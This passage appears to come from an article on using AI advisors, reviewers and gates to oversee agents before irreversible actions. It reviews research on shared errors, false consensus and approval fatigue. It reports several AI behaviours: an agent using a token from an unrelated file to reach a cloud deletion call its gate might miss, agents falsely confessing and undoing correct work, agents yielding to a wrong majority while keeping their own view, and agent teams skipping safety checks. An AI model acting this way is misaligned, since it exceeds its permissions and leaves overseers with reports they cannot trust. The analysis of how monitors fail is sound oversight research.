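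Anthropic's advisor receives the transcript as quoted material under separate instructions, which should avoid much of this bias even when the advisor is the same model. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* suggests pairing one Opus with another for high-stakes tasks "where an independent check matters more than cost". However, the second Opus still has the same training as the first.

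### When a fresh review helps

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The study scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched one. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent and a review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7 percent, significantly worse than the fresh-session review.

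An earlier paper, Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, reported that a fresh session clearly outperformed a single same-session review. In the corrected version, that advantage came from the first run. A fresh session therefore clearly beat asking the same session to review again, but did not clearly beat a single same-session review.

Adding a different model helped more. One fresh review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, and both models missed the other 65. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song scored the reviews automatically, without checking the matches by hand, and couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews against the original output.

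In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the programs that review broke as well as those it fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and each then reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run the code, and had to return a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Right before and after |
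|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 83, then 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 83, then 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106, then 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 106, then 96 |

GPT-5.5 corrected nearly two thirds of its own failures, so same-model review can be worthwhile. Many of those failures were probably slips that a second attempt could fix. Claude took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 over its first drafts, and Xiang and colleagues think it may already have caught most of what a reviewer could find. Neither reviewer corrected more than three of Claude's ten remaining failures, though ten is too few to estimate the correction rate precisely. Failures like these matter most for safety because the writer's own checking missed them.

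GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs, typically by rewriting them. The test gave the reviewer no separate option to leave a draft alone, which may have encouraged rewriting.

Bui and Mai found that a model that answers questions well doesn't necessarily review answers well. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 of 1,000 questions right on their own. They then reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right. Haiku corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, which left 762 right. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 and spoiled 66, which left 813 right. Haiku's final answers were worse than both the draft and its own separate answers, although the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the draft. Both reviewers left more than half of the draft's 214 wrong answers uncorrected.

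### Agreement after discussion

If the advisor objects, a designer may let the two systems discuss the plan until they agree. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls agreement on a wrong conclusion "false consensus" and attributes it to models having the same weaknesses and conforming to each other during the discussion.

Batra and colleagues had three copies of one model answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again over several rounds. In a control, the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses. In two of the three models tested, discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the initial answers. The gain in the third could have been chance. Compared with the control, discussion raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage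 points.

On questions where the three copies initially disagreed, they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. Their agreement after discussion therefore provided almost none of the information that agreement normally does.

An agent that gives in may still hold its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that, in all four models tested, agents that joined a unanimous wrong majority still represented their original premise internally. An operator who sees only the final text would think they had been convinced. The consultation test should therefore record the advisor's first reply, before any discussion.

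### Teams that check less

An advisor can also change how much checking the agent does. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95 percent of cases and keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both.

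The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager. Telling reviewers to test whether each contribution preserved the safety of the whole system didn't work reliably either.

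Across the models, a single agent caught about 24 points more cases than a team. The transcripts suggest this was because teams less often ran the complete program on real data, discovered that it harmed patients, or tried to fix the harm they found. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference was about 4 points. They call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several parties could deal with it.

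The most effective change was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification that everyone received. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent.

The evidence is weaker for a program that recommends news articles, where the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and differences in checking explained less of it. All the models were Claude models, and another Claude model that knew each run's outcome labelled the transcripts. An agent with one advisor is also a much smaller group. Still, the agent might leave a check to the advisor while the advisor assumes that the agent has done it. The operator can test this by counting the agent's own checks in whole runs, with and without an advisor available.

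### When neither system knows

Suppose the agent has 100 plans that are each 60 percent likely to be right, and it acts only when it is at least 80 percent sure. Without an advisor, it would leave all of them to a person or take a safe default.

Now suppose it consults an advisor that knows nothing useful about these cases but approves 90 of the plans, right and wrong alike. The agent treats the advisor as reliable, assuming that it approves 95 percent of sound plans and 20 percent of wrong ones. After an approval, the agent's confidence becomes:

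(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.88

The agent now goes ahead with 90 plans, 36 of them wrong. It was right to be unsure, and the advisor's false approval has left it worse off than no advice would have. If the agent also learns from the advisor's answer, as Kosoy's agent does, the mistake carries over into later decisions.

An advisor that replies "I can't tell" leaves the agent's confidence at 60 percent, and none of the 36 wrong plans goes ahead. To test for this reply, the operator should include cases whose transcripts lack the deciding fact, such as which systems use a volume. The best reply names the missing check. An approval should count as a failure even if the plan is right, because the advisor had no basis for it.

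The system around the advisor also must not treat a missing answer as approval. Anthropic's advisor can decline to advise, and a call can fail because of a time limit or heavy demand. When a call fails, the agent sees the error and continues without further advice. The operator should block irreversible actions when the advisor gives no answer, and test the block with both declined and failed calls.

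## Choosing an advisor and deciding when it must be consulted

An agent's mistake can get past an advisor in three ways. The agent may never ask about it, the advisor may make the same mistake when it sees the case fresh, or the advisor may accept a mistake from the agent that it would have avoided on its own. A better advisor doesn't help if the agent never asks, so the operator should first decide when the agent must consult the advisor, regardless of what the agent believes. The operator should then decide who answers, what the advisor sees, and what the system does when it gets no reliable answer.

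### Requests that do not wait for doubt

How readily an agent asks for advice depends on its model and is hard to predict. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the confidence threshold at which various models stopped acting alone on yes-or-no predictions. The thresholds of Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B differed by 25 percentage points, and those of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini by 38. Upgrading the agent may therefore unintentionally change how often it asks. Longer reasoning, together with stated penalties for errors and requests, brought the models' choices close to optimal. Fine-tuning improved them further, though none of this makes a model ask when it is confident and wrong.

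For irreversible actions, the operator can build the request for advice into the system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that any of three conditions can trigger: the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or it costs more than the agent may spend alone. If an agent wants to delete a volume and is 99 percent sure that it serves only staging, the first condition isn't met, but the list still stops the deletion.

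Such a rule can prevent damage even while the agent still acts on its mistaken belief. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that wreck correct work after being falsely accused of an error. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, a gate that intercepted destructive calls cut needless corrections by about 72 percent, although the agents still often confessed to errors they hadn't made. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence in the workspace before any deletion or rollback reduced the severity of these false confessions by about 57 percent.

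A gate is safer when placed where the action takes effect, for example at a cloud provider that won't delete a live volume without a second approval. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file to call the cloud provider, so a gate on its usual deletion command might have missed the call. LatticeFlow AI, in a catalogue of controls for agents, recommends enforcing restrictions on riskier actions in the tools themselves instead of in the prompt.

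Requiring consultation before listed actions interrupts the agent's work, and somebody has to maintain the list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that a coarse classification of actions blocks safe ones, while a very fine one becomes a maintenance burden. The advisor still sees an unlisted dangerous action only if the agent chooses to ask. Mandatory consultation also doesn't help when the advisor shares the agent's blind spot, because it only corrects the agent's failure to ask.

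### Anthropic's advisor tool

The main commercial example of an AI advisor is the tool that Anthropic launched in April 2026, which is still in beta. A developer names two Claude models, an executor that does the work and an advisor. A consultation then runs like this:

1. The executor calls the advisor in the middle of its turn, and its output pauses.
2. Anthropic's server gives the advisor the whole transcript.
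3. The advisor writes a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, or about 300 to 500 words. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and passes on the advice.
4. The executor resumes and decides what to do with the advice.

A stop signal is therefore still advice, because nothing prevents the executor from carrying on.

The tool also leaves the timing to the executor. Anthropic describes the timing in Claude Code, its coding agent, as "model-driven rather than rule-based" and offers no setting there that forces a call. Through Anthropic's API, developers can force a consultation on a particular request with some older executors, but the newest ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject forced calls.

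For some executors, Anthropic suggests a "hard rule" in the prompt requiring a consultation before the first change to a file or system. The rule covers only the first change, and an agent can disobey it, which it couldn't do with a gate. More consultation also doesn't always improve results. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a close variant of this prompt raised the pass rate by about 7.5 points on coding tasks but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a browsing benchmark. Developers can cap the number of advisor calls in a turn, but an executor that reaches the cap continues without advice, perhaps into the step that most needed review.

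Some evidence supports fixed timing. Sowietzki and colleagues tested a schedule that followed Anthropic's recommendations, with consultations near the start, near the end and when progress stalled. With this schedule, the agent solved 41.3 percent of software repairs, compared with 29.3 percent when the model directing it chose the timing. It also solved more command-line tasks (34.7 against 30.0 percent) but fewer customer service tasks (83.3 against 87.5 percent).

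An operator who wants a mandatory review before deletions has to build it outside the advisor tool. The operator's own program can hold each deletion command, send it to a reviewer in a new conversation, and run it only if the reviewer approves. This works with any executor and any reviewer.

The tool allows a narrower choice of advisors. According to Anthropic, the advisor must be at least as capable as both the executor and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For example, Sonnet 5 can consult Opus 5.5, and models of equal capability, such as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, can advise each other. An agent that runs on Fable 5.2 can consult only Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. These rules are based on capability, not on which mistakes the models share, and every permitted advisor is a Claude model.

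Anthropic's published gains come from its own tests on software repair (the two SWE-bench tests) and on finding obscure facts on the web (BrowseComp):

| Executor and advisor | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 2.7 points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% below Sonnet alone |
| Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp | 41.2%, against 19.7% for Haiku alone | Above Haiku alone, 85% below Sonnet alone |
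| Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro | About 92% of Fable 5's own score | 63% of Fable 5 alone |

The gain in the top row may not come entirely from the advisor, because Sonnet alone used extended reasoning, while the advised Sonnet used Anthropic's recommended prompt without extended reasoning. The bottom row, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, needs a baseline for comparison. The host of the SuperDataScience podcast reported that Sonnet 5 alone passed over 75 percent of the 482 tasks. So even if Fable 5 alone had passed every task, the advisor would have added less than 17 percentage points.

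The results are good evidence that a stronger advisor helps a weaker agent finish more tasks. Haiku's score more than doubled, as one would expect if Opus can handle many cases that Haiku can't. But a task score doesn't measure how many mistakes the two models share, or whether the executor asked for advice before its most harmful mistakes. Fable 5 gave advice about once per task, which leaves most actions unreviewed. Anthropic also notes that the benefit shrinks as the executor's capability approaches the advisor's, so anyone already running the strongest available agent can expect less benefit.

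### A stronger model or a different one

A stronger model from the same developer is the easiest advisor to add, and if it is much more capable than the agent, it avoids repeating many of the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading a 50,000-token transcript and writing 1,800 tokens of reasoning and advice costs about 47 cents. A person who earns $60 an hour costs about as much for half a minute, and may be unavailable when the agent asks. Cost is therefore a poor reason to skip a review before a deletion, though it may be a good reason not to review every edit.

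A model from another developer may repair more repetition, but its origin is only weak evidence that its mistakes differ from the agent's, and bad advice can do harm. Polezhaev and colleagues had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with no special training for the role, advise Qwen3.8-27B, a model from another developer. The agent's success rate rose from 50 to 60 percent on customer-service tasks for a shop. It fell from 74 to 63 percent on similar tasks for an airline, though there were only 20 airline tasks. Kimi K3's own success rate on questions that require combining facts from several passages fell from 38.6 to 30.2 percent when it could consult a copy of itself.

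### Advisors trained on the agent's mistakes

Three papers from autumn 2026 train a small model to advise an agent whose parameters stay fixed. The training rewards the advisor for being useful where the agent fails, which directly discourages it from repeating the agent's mistakes.

In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter advisors for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The advisor either writes advice or abstains before each of the agent's responses, so the agent never has to ask. Training rewards the advisor when the task succeeds. After an imperfect attempt, a reviewing model reads the record and proposes corrections to particular pieces of advice.

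Some of those corrections are useless because the agent would have done the same thing without the advice. The method estimates how much each piece of advice mattered by having the advisor predict the agent's recorded response twice, with the advice and without it. It keeps a correction only if the two predictions differ enough or if the advisor had abstained. This scored 2.5 to 4.9 points higher than keeping the same number of corrections at random.

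The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on BFCL-v3, a test of using software functions over several turns.

| Advisor | Agent: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Agent: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| The agent's own model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 63.1 |

A small model that made results slightly worse before training became a better advisor than a second copy of the agent. Self-advice did help more on tasks where the user had left out necessary information. Claude's success rate on these rose from 47.9 to 62.1 percent when it advised itself, and to 59.2 percent with the trained advisor. But on a separate set of telecom customer-service tasks, self-advice lowered Claude's score from 92.7 to 87.7 percent and Gemini's from 91.5 to 83.6 percent.

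In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) uses one model to write a note on each of the agent's failures, and the notes become a fixed list of specific fixes. The agent then tries every training question with several strategies. A teacher, given the right answers and the agent's results, chooses the strategy and fixes that would have helped, and a small model learns to make the same choices from the question alone.

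With this advice, a commercial research agent satisfied 56.6 percent of the grading criteria on 220 financial questions, up from 52.9 percent, and its cost per question rose from $0.93 to $1.14. The agent's own high-effort mode reached 56.0 percent at $1.81 per question. In a separate test of the teacher's advice, removing the list of fixes eliminated the whole gain.

The critic that Polezhaev and colleagues trained on one small Qwen model also helped larger models it had never advised. Kimi K3 reached 51 percent with this critic on the same questions where using itself as the advisor had lowered its score. The critic transferred less reliably to new kinds of task. On a set of web-search questions, one version of it lowered a larger Qwen model's success rate from 49 to 45 percent.

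All three papers measure success on ordinary tasks, and an advisor can learn only from failures that appear in its training. Koyluoglu's financial advisor learned from 1,819 questions. If an agent makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a set of that size has about a one in six chance of containing an example. An operator who trains an advisor as a safeguard would have to add past incidents and constructed traps to the training set, and hold others out for testing.

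### People

A person may know things that no model has access to, such as which customers still depend on an old server. People make mistakes for different reasons than language models do, so they are less likely to repeat the agent's errors. Founders, engineers and accountants also have something to lose if the answer is wrong.

However, people tire, like the radiologists whose accuracy fell during the morning, and they may not understand the plan. They also approve too readily. After too many prompts, users click approve by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework* calls "approval fatigue." IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, warns that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much, has become a bigger concern as agents have become more capable. It still recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, with regular audits of the people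 who give it. Neither source gives a rate of wrong approvals, so an operator has to measure it by mixing harmless copies of known bad requests into the queue.

Sending people fewer approval prompts should help. In the *Framework*, the system first blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk ones automatically, and sends only the rest to a person. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a careful check lasts two minutes, reviewing them all would take about 33 hours. If fixed rules settle 980 of them, the other 20 take 40 minutes. An AI reviewer could shorten the queue further by rejecting bad requests, but if it also approves requests on its own, the person won't see the bad ones it misses.

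### Checks that are not a model's opinion

Some questions can be answered without judgment. A query to the cloud provider can show which systems use a volume, a test suite can show whether a program runs, and a proof checker can show whether each step of a proof follows. These checks don't share a model's training and their results don't depend on the agent's explanation, so they avoid both repeating the agent's mistakes and approving them.

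Simple rules can also account for much of what looks like good advice. In one of Koyluoglu's experiments, a small agent had to buy products that matched written instructions. It often bought the right shirt in the wrong size, and only 3.8 percent of its purchases were fully correct. Advice that named the size and colour buttons to click raised this to 19.4 percent, but a simple text-matching rule could have copied those values from the instructions. The complete advice, which included what the advisor had learned from the agent's past runs, raised it to 23.2 percent.

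A fixed check finds only what its designer anticipated. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a layer that screens agents' actions, fixed rules alone missed 6.1 percent of the actions they should have caught. Adding a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge for cases the rules didn't decide reduced this to 0.9 percent without changing the 2.1 percent false-alarm rate. This result strongly supports using an AI reviewer alongside the rules.

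A check also loses its independence if the agent writes it. An agent that believes staging volumes are separate will probably write a test that assumes so, and the test will pass. A proof checker has a similar limit. It verifies that the proof establishes the stated property, but somebody still has to decide whether it is the right property.

### Choosing between two advisors

Take again the agent that makes 10,000 decisions, gets 500 wrong, and asks for help on 200 of its errors and 800 of its correct decisions. Suppose it can have one of two advisors:

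- The strong advisor is 97 percent accurate. All 300 of its errors are also errors of the agent's, so it shares 60 percent of the agent's mistakes.
- The different advisor is only 90 percent accurate, but its errors are independent of the agent's. It is wrong on 50 of the agent's 500 errors and on 950 of the other 9,500 decisions.

In the comparison rows, both systems judge every decision and a third party settles the disagreements.

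| Errors that remain | Strong advisor (97%) | Different advisor (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral, only where the agent asks | 420 | 400 |
| Deferral on every decision | 300 | 1,000 |
| Comparison, third party always right | At most 300 | At most 50 |
| Comparison, third party wrong one time in ten | At most 320 | At most 190 |
| Disagreements to settle | 200 | 1,400 |

If the agent hands over every decision, the strong advisor is much better, and the different one doubles the number of errors. Under comparison, the different advisor is better because its 950 separate mistakes cause interruptions instead of wrong actions. If the agent defers only when in doubt, the two perform about equally. The different advisor corrects 180 errors but turns 80 good decisions into bad ones, while the strong advisor corrects 80 errors and spoils no good decisions.

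The 1,400 disagreements might make comparison impractical for routine work, but the operator could compare only the irreversible actions. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, with the same error rates. The agent would get 50 wrong. The different advisor would let at most 5 of these errors through and cause 140 disagreements, 95 of them over actions that were fine. The strong advisor would let up to 30 errors through and cause 20 disagreements. For deletions and payments, many operators would accept 95 needless delays to stop another 25 errors. The operator could sensibly use both advisors, with the strong one advising on ordinary work and the different one able to veto irreversible actions.

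A weak but different model also works better with a veto than with a vote on a panel. Its mistakes can become the panel's answer in a majority vote, whereas a veto can only delay or block an action.

### What the advisor sees

An advisor without the relevant facts can't correct a mistake about them. In another of Koyluoglu's experiments, the advisor helped an agent write database queries but saw only the question and a hint, not a list of the database's tables. The most useful advice would have named the right tables and explained how to join them. Accuracy rose from 40.0 to 43.1 percent, about 27 percent of the gain possible with the best strategy for each question.

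An advisor that is given everything sees the agent's framing along with the facts, and that framing leads it to approve. For irreversible actions, a good compromise is to give the advisor the user's request, the exact command and the relevant records, but none of the agent's reasoning. The operator's program should fetch the records, because the agent may never have looked them up.

Anthropic's tool always sends the full transcript, so this arrangement also requires a separate review call. An operator who wants to audit the advice needs an advisor whose replies Anthropic returns as readable text, such as Opus 4.8. A limit on reply length can also cut off a warning at the end of a reply. In Anthropic's tests, a cap of 1,024 tokens cut off about 10 percent of the advisor's replies.

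### When no reliable answer comes back

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of escalation that suits irreversible actions. The system registers the pending decision, notifies the reviewer and suspends the agent until the reviewer responds. If the reviewer times out or crashes, the volume stays in place. In practice, the agent could continue with reversible work while it waits.

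Products built for productivity often let the agent continue when a consultation fails, as Anthropic's tool does. In Claude Code, if Anthropic's servers refuse the chosen pair of models, the session continues without an advisor and, according to Anthropic, the user sees no error. An operator could go weeks without realizing that no advisor was running.

*AgentTrust* shows a subtler version of the problem. Its judge can change an approval to a warning or a block only when its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the fixed rules' verdict stands, so an action the rules allow goes ahead even if the judge has doubts. That is reasonable for routine actions, where acting on every doubt would cause many false alarms. For irreversible actions, the operator should reverse this default so that any doubt from the judge stops the action.

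If testing shows that the advisor repeats the agent's errors on a certain kind of case, such as questions about shared storage, the system should ignore its answers on those cases, however confident they sound. It should instead consult a person, look up the record, or stop. Where stopping is itself dangerous and no qualified advisor exists, Plaut and colleagues' advice to avoid the application applies.

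### What a safety claim should document

Anyone who claims that an advisor makes an agent safe should be able to show:

- which actions always trigger a request, where the system enforces this, and what happens to actions that nobody listed;
- how often the agent asks about its other errors before acting, with irreversible ones counted separately;
- who or what the advisor is, including the model version, and exactly what information and tools it has;
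- how many of the agent's own errors the advisor repeats, with the number of cases and the range of rates that fits them;
- how often it approves wrong plans and opposes sound ones when it sees what it will see in production;
- how often the agent acts on a correction, since ignored advice was the main cause of 58 percent of the software-repair failures that remained with Sowietzki and colleagues' learned controller;
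- what the system does when the advisor is unsure, declines, fails or reaches its limit of calls, with a test of each case;
- the date of these tests, and which changes to the models, prompts or tools require running them again.
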